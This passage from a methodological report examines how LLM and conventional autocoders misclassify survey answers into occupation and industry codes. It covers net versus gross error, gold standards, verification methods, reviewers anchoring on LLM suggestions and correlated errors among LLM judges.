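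Langezaal and colleagues used the codes to identify jobs that had exposed people to hazards, and their results give an idea of the net errors. OPERAG's codes correctly classified exposure to aromatic solvents for 89.9% of all jobs, but for only 72.7% of the 8,635 jobs with exposure. They missed about 2,360 exposed jobs and wrongly added about 1,280 others, so the total was about 12% too low. For metals, they missed nearly a fifth of the 4,305 exposed jobs but wrongly added slightly more than they missed, so the total was within about 2% of the experts'.

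A common way to summarize results over many categories is macro-F1. The F1 score of one category combines its precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, counting rare and common ones equally. OPERAG's macro-F1 was 0.39, a little below its accuracy, and 55 rare codes scored zero. Langezaal and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that OPERAG doesn't favor common occupations the way programs trained on coded data do. That seems right, but the gap is small partly because some of the most common codes had such low scores.

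Soria found a wider gap in a different task, in which eight LLMs marked which themes appeared in 3,200 open-ended survey answers. The LLMs agreed with a consensus of human coders on 82–97% of decisions per theme, but their macro-F1 was lower, as one would expect with rare themes. If a theme appears in 3% of answers, a model that never assigns it agrees with the humans 97% of the time but has an F1 of zero.

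### An LLM against interviewers in Zambia

Interviewers for Zambia's labor force survey code answers in the field, choosing from 436 occupations and 419 industries. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs on 1,000 answers that officials at the national statistics agency had also coded. The best LLMs matched the officials on 62.5% of occupations and 65.5% of industries, compared with about 51% and 48% for the interviewers.

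A sample of 1,000 is too small to measure accuracy in rare occupations. To see how the totals would change, Rossow and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on the answers of 7,701 workers from the 2022 survey and compared its codes with the interviewers'. The difference rates in this table follow from their counts:

| Major group | Interviewers' share | GPT-5 mini's share | Gross difference rate | Net difference rate |
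|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8.9% | 1.8% | 8.4% | −7.1% |
| Armed forces | 1.6% | 0.03% | 1.6% | −1.6% |
| Services and sales workers | 27.7% | 32.8% | 15.4% | +5.1% |
| Skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers | 16.0% | 18.1% | 5.2% | +2.1% |
| Elementary occupations | 15.7% | 14.9% | 12.2% | −0.8% |

The interviewers and GPT-5 mini had more disagreements about who worked in elementary occupations than about who was a manager, but the disagreements about elementary occupations went both ways and nearly canceled out. The disagreements about managers mostly went one way, with 595 people coded as managers only by the interviewers and 51 only by GPT-5 mini.

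Rossow and colleagues tested whether this one-sidedness could be chance, using Bowker's test of symmetry. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of people whom the interviewers put in group $i$ and GPT-5 mini in group $j$. If the disagreements had no direction, $n_{ij}$ and $n_{ji}$ would be about equal for every pair of groups. The test adds up the departures from this:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(n_{ij} - n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij} + n_{ji}}$$

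With 44 pairs of groups to compare, chance alone would give a value of about 44. The actual value was 968.

The test shows that the two sources differ systematically, but not which is wrong. GPT-5 mini agreed with the officials on the major group 9.4 percentage points more often than the interviewers did, so some of the shift probably corrects interviewers' errors. For instance, the interviewers may have coded police officers as armed forces, while the prompt distinguished soldiers from police. But as with Classifier 1, good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate share for each group.

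This matters for Rossow and colleagues' suggestion that Zambia may be turning into a service economy, without growth in manufacturing, faster than people had thought. To support it, one would need to know GPT-5 mini's net error for each group and industry. The 1,000 answers that officials coded could provide a rough estimate for the large groups and industries.

### Why particular categories lose cases

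When an answer is vague, picking the most likely code tends to move cases from small categories into large ones, as it did with the waiters and food servers. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person who wrote answer $x$ belongs to category $j$, which depends on the size of the category:

$$P(j \mid x) \propto P(x \mid j)\,P(j)$$

$P(x \mid j)$ is the chance that someone in category $j$ would write answer $x$, and $P(j)$ is the category's overall share. Suppose that 30% of truck drivers and 30% of taxi drivers write only "driver", that nobody else does, and that the training data contain five times as many truck drivers as taxi drivers. The probability that someone who writes "driver" is a truck driver is then 5/6, or 83%, just above the Census Bureau's cutoff of 0.82. A program that has learned these proportions will therefore code everyone in both groups who writes "driver" as a truck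 driver, without sending any of them to a clerk.

Australia's national occupation coder is a hierarchical support vector machine, a conventional classifier rather than an LLM. The Australian Bureau of Statistics trained it on past job descriptions and planned to use it for the 2026 census, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*. The bureau's *WoAG Occupation Coding Service User Guide* (2025) warns that if an answer names two jobs, the program defaults to whatever is most common in its training data. The program also treats every text as a job description, so it codes "prisoner" as a correctional officer and "student" as a student services adviser.

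An LLM that codes from a prompt, without training on survey answers, relies on what is typical in its general training text, which may not fit the country or the survey. In early tests, Rossow and colleagues found that models often classified a Zambian who wrote "selling chicken" as a fast-food worker at a chain restaurant. Most models also failed to correctly code a brewer of kachasu, a homemade spirit that is illegal in Zambia and so unlikely to be sold in shops or markets. The researchers then put these cases into the prompt as worked examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes were in the final results.

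Langezaal and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poor results for directors and chief executives. ISCO-88 distinguishes them from general managers by company size, which the answers rarely mention. OPERAG tended to choose codes for managers of small companies, which are more common in general. The experts probably looked up some of the companies online, or they may have had a rule that a "boss" is a director. So the poor results for directors may be due more to missing information than to bias in the LLM.

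#### Prompts and label definitions

The descriptions of the categories given to the model also affect accuracy. *Between the Embedding and the Prompt* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2026) reports 119 experiments on German survey answers that varied the occupation descriptions, the embedding models (which turn texts into vectors), the LLMs and the prompts. Changing only the descriptions moved the accuracy of retrieval, the step that finds candidate codes, by 8–23 percentage points and the accuracy of the final codes by 11–21 points. The effect of assigning the model a role in the prompt differed between LLMs, so a prompt that works well with one model needs retesting with another.

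These are effects on overall accuracy, but they probably differ between categories. A longer description gives a category more words for an answer to match. Rossow and colleagues' worked examples show how a prompt can also move cases directly. One assigns the chicken seller to street food sellers because informal trade is common in Zambia, although according to its explanation a market seller would also be plausible. Another has the model assume that all soldiers are commissioned officers unless the answer states otherwise. The officials presumably code soldiers this way too, but a private who describes himself only as a soldier will then always count as an officer, just as the dictionary rule sent every "telephone operator" to the same code.

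The order of the categories can also matter, because LLMs sometimes favor options near the beginning or end of a list. Langezaal and colleagues think this contributed to OPERAG's poor results for directors, whose code tended to come well down the list of candidates. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey* (2025), a study of LLMs coding German survey answers, shuffled the categories for every answer. Shuffling stops the same category from always benefiting, though it doesn't remove the preference for certain positions.

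#### Candidates lost at retrieval

A prompt that defines hundreds of codes gets very long, so several systems retrieve a shortlist first, including those of Rossow and colleagues and of Bach, Klamm and colleagues (2025, *From Job Titles to ISCO Codes*). If the right code isn't on the shortlist, the LLM can't choose it.

OPERAG first uses an embedding model to find the 30 index entries closest to the answer. Qwen3-14B, an LLM small enough for an ordinary computer, then picks the five best entries and chooses one of them. It repeats both steps five times, and OPERAG assigns the code chosen most often. The experts' code was among the 30 entries for 87.8% of jobs and among the five for 69.4%, and it was the final choice for 42.6%. So out of every 100 jobs, OPERAG lost the experts' code for about 12 at retrieval, 18 when it cut the list to five and 27 at the final choice.

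Retrieval caused the fewest losses overall, but they were concentrated in certain categories. The embedding model often missed administrative associate professionals, because people in this group describe their work in general terms such as "director" that don't resemble the index entry. The entries also list similar jobs that belong elsewhere, and Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the embedding model can't tell these exclusions from the inclusions, so it may retrieve an entry for a job that the entry explicitly excludes.

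In Zambia the right code was among the 20 candidates for 90.6% of occupations and 88.1% of industries, so an LLM that has to choose from those candidates can't be more accurate than that.

#### Remembering the code list

An LLM asked to produce a code from memory might get the codes for common occupations right but get others wrong or invent them, which would reduce accuracy most in rare categories. The studies here contain little direct evidence of this because their designs avoid the problem. OPERAG and the Zambian system put candidate codes and definitions in the prompt, and the Census Bureau's program can only choose from the codes in its output layers.

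The Bureau's solution has a drawback for rare categories, though. An output layer learns each code from examples, and it has few examples of codes that clerks rarely assigned. Beckhusen and colleagues list new and emerging occupations as a weakness of the design and note that updating the model can take a long time. Semantic search can add new titles without retraining.

#### Leftover categories

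"Not elsewhere classified" categories are difficult for any program that matches answers to categories by similarity. A person belongs in one because no other category fits, so a coder has to rule out the others, and the category's definition may have little in common with the person's answer. Rossow and colleagues noticed in early tests that such codes rarely ranked in the top 20, so they always added the most similar of these codes to the list of candidates.

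LLMs do not always avoid leftover categories. OPERAG hardly ever found the one for administrative associate professionals, but it put 14.4% of the directors into "general managers not elsewhere classified", presumably because that group's definition resembles what managers write.

Declining to code an answer has a similar effect to putting it in a leftover category. In the 119 experiments, models handled abstention differently. If one LLM leaves vague answers uncoded and another spreads them over the categories, their category totals will differ even if they agree on all the clear answers.

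### Errors that depend on who wrote the text

OPERAG codes primary school teachers much better than bookkeepers, so its error rate depends on the category. A classifier can also code two people in the same occupation differently because they describe it differently. If the wording varies with gender, region or education, the classifier will make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

Comparing overall accuracy between men and women mixes errors that depend on the occupation with errors that depend on who wrote the text. Suppose that 80 of 100 women are primary school teachers and 20 are taxi drivers, while 20 of 100 men are teachers and 80 are drivers. A program that coded each occupation as accurately as OPERAG did would be right for about 85% of the women and 54% of the men, even if it coded men and women in the same occupation equally well. Testing whether the writer's gender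 affects accuracy therefore requires comparing men and women within the same occupation.

Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, in *Mind the Gap*, did this with German job titles, most of which have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for "author". They took 39 titles that appeared in both forms in a 2019 telephone survey. For each form, they retrieved the five closest of Germany's 1,286 occupation codes, using all 35 combinations of five embedding models and seven versions of the occupation descriptions.

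Depending on the combination, the masculine and feminine forms led to different lists for 54–82% of the titles. These percentages count any pair of lists that differ in at least one of five codes, even if the first suggestion is the same, so they are not error rates. For "Autor" and "Autorin", the first suggestion was the same, but the list for "Autor" included composer and publishing manager, while the list for "Autorin" included editor and notary. Embedding models can also react to trivial changes such as capitalization, so some of the difference may have little to do with gender.

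Kononykhina and colleagues also checked how often the list contained the code that professional coders had chosen. The gap between feminine and masculine titles was largest for an OpenAI model from 2024, which found that code for 28 of 39 feminine titles (72%) and 21 of 39 masculine ones (54%). If final codes followed the same pattern, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would appear to be 57% female. But the gap is only seven titles and is the largest of 35 comparisons, so it could partly be due to chance. An IBM model did 15 points better on masculine titles with one version of the descriptions and was otherwise balanced. For the other three models, the gaps were below 10 points and changed direction from one version to another.

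The study shows that the gendered form of a job title changes the suggestions, but it gives only weak evidence that they are worse for one gender. It tested only the retrieval step. An LLM choosing from the shortlist might recognize that "Autor" and "Autorin" are the same job, but it couldn't recover a code missing from the list.

Differences between individual answers are much larger than this. Across the 119 experiments, the intraclass correlation for how respondents describe their work was 0.76, meaning that 76% of the variation in results was between units, presumably individual people's answers. At that level, some answers get the right code from almost any combination of model and prompt and others from almost none, so changing the model or taking a vote among several would do little for the hardest answers.

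The two kinds of error overlap because people in some occupations write vaguer answers than others. The answer "teacher" is nearly enough to code a teacher, while "manager" leaves out the size and often the kind of company. In Zambia, interviewers add to the problem by writing down only a few words even when the respondent gives a long description. Rossow and colleagues recommend that they record more detail, such as whether a farmer grows crops mainly for the family or for sale.

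*SOCbot* (2026) describes a British system in which an LLM in the questionnaire software codes job titles during the interview. If a title is too vague to code, the respondent is asked about tasks, industry or qualifications. The system's reliability was comparable to that of trained human coders, but this overall measure doesn't show whether the follow-up questions help with bookkeepers and managers as much as with occupations that were already easy to code.

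## How is the right code established when experts disagree?

The accuracy figures for OPERAG and the Zambian interviewers come from comparing their codes with codes assigned by experts or officials, which the researchers treated as correct. If those reference codes contain mistakes, the error rates will be wrong too. Agencies try to prevent this by having several experts code the same cases independently and asking senior experts to settle disagreements. The resulting codes are called a gold standard.

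Someone first has to decide what "right" means. In Lyberg's example, a dentist writes "brain surgeon" on the form. Lyberg counts the code for brain surgeons as correct, because the mistake is the respondent's. This rule is practical for checking coders, but it would mislead a researcher counting dentists.

### The BLS gold standard

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects about 300,000 descriptions of workplace injuries a year from employers. In a typical case, a nurse strains their lower back trying to catch a slipping patient. The BLS assigns separate codes for the nurse's occupation, the strain, the lower back, the event ("overexertion in catching") and the source of the injury, here the patient.

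The BLS economist Alexander Measure (2017) describes in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* how the agency built a gold standard for these codes. It took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011, hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions. The experts had to code the cases without looking at earlier coded data or discussing the cases with anyone. Experts in the national office then reviewed the codes and settled the disagreements. One of these reviewers judged two cases too unclear for a reliable occupation code, so the BLS left them out when it evaluated occupation coding.

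Hiding the original codes kept the experts from leaning on them. Using different regions presumably helped because coders in one office learn the same habits. Oh (2024) mentions in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* that BLS coders were inconsistent across regions, which was one reason the agency turned to computers.

On average, two regional experts agreed on a code only 70.4% of the time. One can work out from this how often the national office had to step in. Three experts make three pairs. If all three choose the same code, all three pairs agree, and if two choose the same code, one pair agrees. With $u$ as the share of unanimous codes and $s$ as the share of two-to-one splits,

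$$u + \frac{s}{3} = 0.704$$

Since $u + s$ can't exceed 1, $u$ must be between 56% and 70%. The regional experts therefore disagreed on between 30% and 44% of the codes.

A single expert would have been a poor standard. Suppose each expert is right with probability $a$, their mistakes are unrelated, and two experts never make the same mistake. Two experts then agree only when both are right, so $a^2 = 0.704$ and $a$ is about 84%. Measured against one such expert, a perfect program would appear wrong 16% of the time. Even the codes the BLS originally used for publication, which had gone through automated checks and state and national review, matched the gold standard on only about 68% of occupations.

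The senior experts can be wrong too. Lyberg writes that there are no experts in complex coding, if an expert is someone who is always right. In the evaluation of Sweden's 1970 census, five expert coders coded the same material twice and changed a considerable share of their own codes, which the agency was using as the true ones. The standard datasets for testing AI models have a similar problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, cite an audit of ten of the most widely used test sets that found at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average.

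### Checking a code while looking at it

The cheapest way to check a code is to show it to a second coder along with the respondent's answer. The second coder changes the code only if it looks wrong. Statistics Sweden used this method, called dependent verification, in the 1965 census and considered no alternative until discouraging results arrived from the US Census Bureau.

In 1967 the agency tested how well it had worked. Three especially skilled coders independently coded a sample of census forms that verifiers had already checked. The code that at least two of them chose became the standard, and an expert decided the cases in which all three differed. Lyberg then compared this standard with the original clerk's code and with the code after verification. In one of the four subsamples, the results for an easy variable and a hard one were:

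| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Codes compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before verification | 19 (1.6%) | 80 (14.6%) |
| Wrong after verification | 9 (0.8%) | 53 (9.7%) |
| Share of errors removed | 53% | 34% |

So the verifiers removed the smallest share of errors from the variable that needed checking most. The test may be a little unfair to them, because a code that matched the outvoted expert in a two-to-one split counted as an error. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent verification leaves half of the errors uncorrected, and Lyberg and Dean later wrote that the correction rate is often below 50%, "sometimes considerably less". In the 1965 census, the cost of verification was more than 20% of the cost of the original coding.

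If $p$ is the error rate of the first coder and $\pi$ is the share of errors that the verifier corrects, the error rate after verification is

$$p_{\text{out}} = p\,(1-\pi)$$

Lyberg uses this to argue that agencies should have their better coders code and their weaker coders verify, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Suppose half of the coders make mistakes in 20% of cases and the other half in 10%, and that either group would catch half of the errors it reviews. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group verifies, 10% of the codes are still wrong at the end. If they swap roles, only 5% are. Evaluations suggested that $\pi$ was fairly stable, but Lyberg reports that managers were reluctant to assign their best coders to the initial coding.

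Dependent verification also does little about errors that go mostly in one direction. In the waiter example, the autocoder coded 12 food servers as waiters and two waiters as food servers, so it counted ten waiters too many. If a verifier caught half of each kind of error, six food servers would still be coded as waiters and one waiter as a food server, leaving the waiter count five too high. The real result would probably be worse, because the most common confusions are usually the most plausible, and a verifier is more likely to accept a plausible code.

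Agencies also get a misleading error rate if they estimate it from the verifiers' corrections. If 200 of 1,000 codes are wrong and the verifiers change 100 of them, the recorded error rate will be 10% instead of 20%.

### Coding the case again from scratch

In independent verification, two or more people code the same case without seeing one another's codes, and a rule then decides which code to keep. The 1960 US census used three coders and kept any code that at least two of them chose. If all three chose different codes, the case needed special treatment.

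Because a third coder can't change the outcome when the first two agree, the US and Swedish censuses of 1970 started with two coders and brought in a third only when they differed. If the first two agree on 80% of cases, this takes an average of 2.2 codings per case instead of three. It is still expensive, and the coders must not see each other's codes. The usual options were to cover up each code before passing on the form, photocopy the forms, or have the coders write on separate sheets. Lyberg thought separate sheets worked best. By 1986, independent verification had largely replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden.

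A majority can be wrong if the coders share a mistake. Lyberg gives an example from cause-of-death coding. An instruction tells coders to assign code 111 if the certificate lists diagnosis X, and a later instruction tells them to change 111 to 123 if it also lists diagnosis Y. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a third who reads both, and the agency will record an error against the careful coder. Staff at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare tested whether poor coders harm good ones in this way and rejected the idea. Lyberg still thinks it must happen now and then, especially during a census, when new instructions keep coming out and some coders learn them late.

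In a series of US tests from the 1970s, an expert reviewed occupation codes on which coders had agreed and judged 0.7% to 1.8% of them wrong. If two coders each make mistakes in 10% of cases and the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of cases, and they will agree on the same wrong code in less than 1%. The coders in these tests therefore probably shared some mistakes, though not many. Since only one expert judged the codes, some of the supposed errors may have been the expert's own.

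### People reviewing an LLM's labels

A person who approves or corrects an LLM's labels is doing dependent verification. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much the LLM's suggestions influence the reviewer in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York excerpts were about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic and had 20 possible labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw an LLM's labels either listed under the excerpt or already highlighted.

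Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81–87% when they saw the suggestions. The share of these labels chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. The annotators were not faster with suggestions, although they had one extra question to answer. Most groups felt more confident that they understood the task.

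Schroeder and colleagues then evaluated GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For one label, on health education by community organizations, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. So a team that built its gold standard by correcting an LLM's labels could conclude that the LLM was nearly as good as its annotators, when much of the agreement came from showing them the LLM's suggestions.

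GPT-4's suggestions also changed the totals. Annotators who worked alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, the fewest for any personal motivation. With the suggestions, the count was 19, which tied for second highest.

These labels are partly a matter of interpretation, so the annotators weren't necessarily wrong to accept the suggestions. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had overlooked. But GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the labels of people who worked alone (0.47 and 0.44). The two LLMs therefore seem to share an interpretation of some labels that differs from the usual human one, and the suggestions pulled people toward it.

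Schroeder and colleagues caution that expert annotators might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. Both models are also old. A current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but reviewers who rarely find a mistake may check less carefully.

The BLS planned an experiment on the same question ten years earlier. According to *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2015), the agency was considering showing its coders the codes that its autocoder suggested for injury reports. It had too few coders for a large experiment, so it planned to recruit online workers with a record of accurate categorization and have each choose job titles for 24 invented cases. The workers would see the suggestions either before or after making their own choice. Some would read that the autocoder was highly accurate and others that it might make mistakes. Some would see the autocoder's probability for each code,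 others a ranking, and others only the codes.

In half of the cases, the suggestions would include several plausible codes, such as firefighter, emergency medical technician and fire inspector. In the other half, only one would fit, as with firefighter, police officer and lifeguard. Kaplan had no firm prediction, because people might accept suggestions to save effort or distrust a computer even when it was better than they were. The BLS doesn't appear to have published the results, so it isn't clear how much suggested codes affect human coders.

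A simple precaution is to show annotators the LLM's suggestion only after they have decided. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that did this when labeling attributes of speakers in several languages. The first judgments stayed independent, and the team could still use the LLM to find things the annotators had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "this doesn't look vegetarian", which pointed to a vegetarian speaker. Researchers should measure the LLM's accuracy against annotators' first judgments, or have an expert settle the differences without knowing which code came from the LLM.

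### LLMs checking LLMs

An LLM that sees a label and decides whether it is right is also doing dependent verification. Teams that want independent verification can have several LLMs label the same text separately and take the majority label. Yan (2026) reports in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Code “Other/Specify” Responses in Surveys* that the US survey organization NORC is considering this. Because the models learn from similar data, they may still make the same mistakes.

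Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they may have a larger proportion of those mistakes in common.

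Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

How often two models miss the same case depends on both their error rates and the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for models that judge whether claims are true. If model 1 accepts a share $p_1$ of the false claims, model 2 accepts a share $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

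$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose that one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims, so the first model exposes 90% of the second one's mistakes by disagreeing with it. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation $\rho$ of about 0.25 for models' text answers. At that correlation, both models accept about 2.1% of the false claims, and the first model exposes only 57% of the second one's mistakes. This is not much better than what Statistics Sweden expected from a verifier who could see the original code.

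With hundreds of occupation codes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the comparison would expose somewhat more than this. How much more depends on how often they choose the same wrong code.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their text answers, and found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the models in mixed pairs both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and mixed pairs did slightly worse with a second way of reading the activity. The models' individual accuracy mattered at least as much as their differences.

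#### How many votes a panel is worth

The effect of correlated errors on a larger panel can be expressed as a number of independent votes. For $k$ models with an average error correlation $\bar\phi$, the standard formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The denominator has the same form as the factor by which clerks' habits inflate the coding variance, but it applies to models that share a tendency instead of cases that share a clerk. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLMs from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority label of 100 human annotators per pair. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not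 raise this above 2.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten LLM judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The judges had a lower average correlation, 0.21, and together were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Human annotators aren't fully independent either. Kohli's corresponding figure for them on the sentence pairs was 5.8.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a task of choosing between two explanations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 15 models on legal questions. In three of the four cases, the best single model was clearly more accurate than the majority vote:

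| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the legal questions, at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Voting is still useful when nobody knows which model is best, because earlier work found that panels beat the average model, and Kohli's results don't contradict that. Finding the best model requires trusted labels, but a team that has them can usually do better than a vote.

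Models can agree unanimously on a wrong label. All nine models in Kohli's panel agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous labels were wrong. On 51 pairs, all nine models were wrong, although they didn't always choose the same wrong label. About half of the errors on these 51 pairs were false contradictions, while the annotators labeled only 16.5% of all 1,000 pairs as contradictions. A majority vote would therefore tend to count too many contradictions, and adding more models of the same kind would not fix this.

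#### Why the errors coincide

Some texts are hard for everyone. He and Schonlau (2021), in *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, found that statistical models and human coders make similar mistakes, and that two very different models had highly correlated errors, so a second automatic coder would add almost nothing. But difficulty doesn't fully explain shared errors. Kohli grouped the first set of sentence pairs by how much the human annotators had disagreed, and that disagreement accounted for only 7–14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have had.

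*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even LLMs and a different kind of AI judge make correlated errors. The possible causes it lists include similar training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions that the human raters follow, and disagreement among those raters. Because the raters may disagree, some of the models' "errors" may be weaknesses in the human ratings used as the standard.

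Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that the pattern of errors depends heavily on the task, so comparing one or two models is not enough. They recommend comparing several LLMs with expert coders and with a model trained on labeled examples.

Some statistical methods estimate each coder's confusion matrix from the pattern of agreement between coders, without any true codes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that the usual methods assume coders err independently once the true code is fixed, and that LLMs violate this assumption. If most of the models share a mistake, the method will treat it as the true code and count the correct models as wrong. Kohli tried one such method and a vote weighted by accuracy, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap.

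Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that models share some errors without using any labels. They ask each model about two claims of which exactly one is true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and if two models accept both claims in the same pair, they share that mistake. Codes also exclude one another, so one could ask a model separately whether an answer belongs to waiters and whether it belongs to food servers. The method can't detect an ordinary miscoding, in which a model would consistently accept the wrong code and reject the right one.

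Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the models' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. People would have to label these examples without seeing the models' answers, much as the BLS experts did.

### Cases with no single right code

Experts sometimes disagree because an answer fits two codes. Measure gives the example of an employer who lists a worker's job as "firefighter/paramedic". Firefighters and paramedics have separate codes, the guidelines allow only one, and the job title doesn't indicate which to choose. Coders choose differently, so at least one of them is officially wrong. Measure argues that a better autocoder can't solve this, and that the BLS would have to change either the questions it asks or its list of codes.

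Sweden merged some of its occupation codes for 1975 because many vague answers in the 1970 census didn't fit such detailed codes. It combined chemists with physicists, tailors with dressmakers, and telephone operators at telephone companies with those in other offices. This made the coding easier to control, and the agency decided it could do without the finer distinctions. In an evaluation of the Swedish Labor Force Survey, only about 24% of the errors in industry codes were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the code list or from coders' aids for applying it. An LLM team could check for a similar problem by having two people label a sample separately. If they keep confusing the same two labels, the definitions may be at fault.

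When a list has to stay as it is, the gold standard can accept more than one code for some cases. Statistics Sweden did a mild version of this when it graded the errors in the 1965 test. It treated a code that none of the three skilled coders had chosen as a serious or very serious disagreement, and a code that one of them had chosen as a less serious one. Accepting more than one code is fairer to the coder, but it can hide errors in one direction. Suppose that 500 truck drivers and 100 taxi drivers all write only "driver", and the standard accepts either code. A program that codes all 600 as truck drivers will score perfectly on these cases, but its count of taxi drivers will be 100 too low.

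Another option is to record how the experts split instead of only the majority code. This suits questions such as whether a comment is hostile, where a researcher may want to know the range of human opinion. It works less well for occupations. If two of three experts choose "firefighter" for "firefighter/paramedic", it doesn't follow that two thirds of the people with this job title mainly fight fires.

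The third possibility is a code for "cannot tell". Lyberg calls such codes "trash categories" and thinks agencies should use them more often. Many errors in the 1970 Swedish census happened because administrators feared large "non-specified" groups, so coders had to guess. But if coders use the trash categories whenever they are in doubt, the detailed tables lose much of their value. The missing cases can also bias the results, since people in some occupations write vaguer answers than others.

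In 1975, Sweden used these codes more freely and then collected complete information on a sample of the vague cases. The agency could, for example, phone 60 of the 600 drivers. If 50 drove trucks and 10 drove taxis, it would add 500 to the total for truck drivers and 100 to the total for taxi drivers, without deciding what any of the other 540 people do. A team that lets an LLM answer "cannot tell" could do the same by having people look into a random sample of those cases, as long as more information about them exists.

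## How can errors be found category by category?

Once experts have settled the correct codes for a set of test cases, an agency can compare them with the autocoder's codes one category at a time. For decades, agencies seldom did this. Lyberg and Dean complained in 1992 that most research on automated coding had aimed to raise the share of answers that programs could code, and that surprisingly few studies had examined quality. The existing studies often did not make clear how the researchers had obtained the correct codes, whether exact matches had fewer errors than looser ones, or how the number of cases per code affected the results.

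Comparisons between systems were also rare. Lyberg and Dean knew of only one exception, the US Census Bureau, which had tried several programs on the same 132,000 answers from the 1980 census.

### Enough test cases in every category

The 1980 file was stratified by code, meaning each category had its own quota of cases. Gillman and Appel describe a later file, the 1990 Validation Sample, which had 150 cases per code and about 69,000 in all.

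With 150 cases, an agency can measure a category's error rate roughly. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{150}} = 0.024$$

so the estimate will usually be within about 5 percentage points of the truth. That is enough to tell a category with 10% errors from one with 25%, but not from one with 12%.

A random sample of 1,000 cases, like the one behind the BLS gold standard, is too small to find errors in each of 570 occupations, because it has fewer than two cases per occupation on average. An occupation with 0.1% of all workers would be missing from 37% of such samples, and a random sample would need 150,000 cases to include about 150 of its workers. LLM teams usually have an easier job, since 150 texts for each of 12 labels is only 1,800.

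Stratifying distorts some of the results, though. Suppose a team draws 150 texts from each category of a large file with the same mix as the four-category example, and Classifier 1 codes them. It gets about 148 right in A, 147 in B, 100 in C and 60 in D, so it looks 76% accurate instead of 95%. Precision for B is also lower, at 51% (147 of the 289 texts coded B) compared with 87% in the full file. Recall is unaffected. To correct accuracy and precision, the team has to weight each text by its category's share of the full file.

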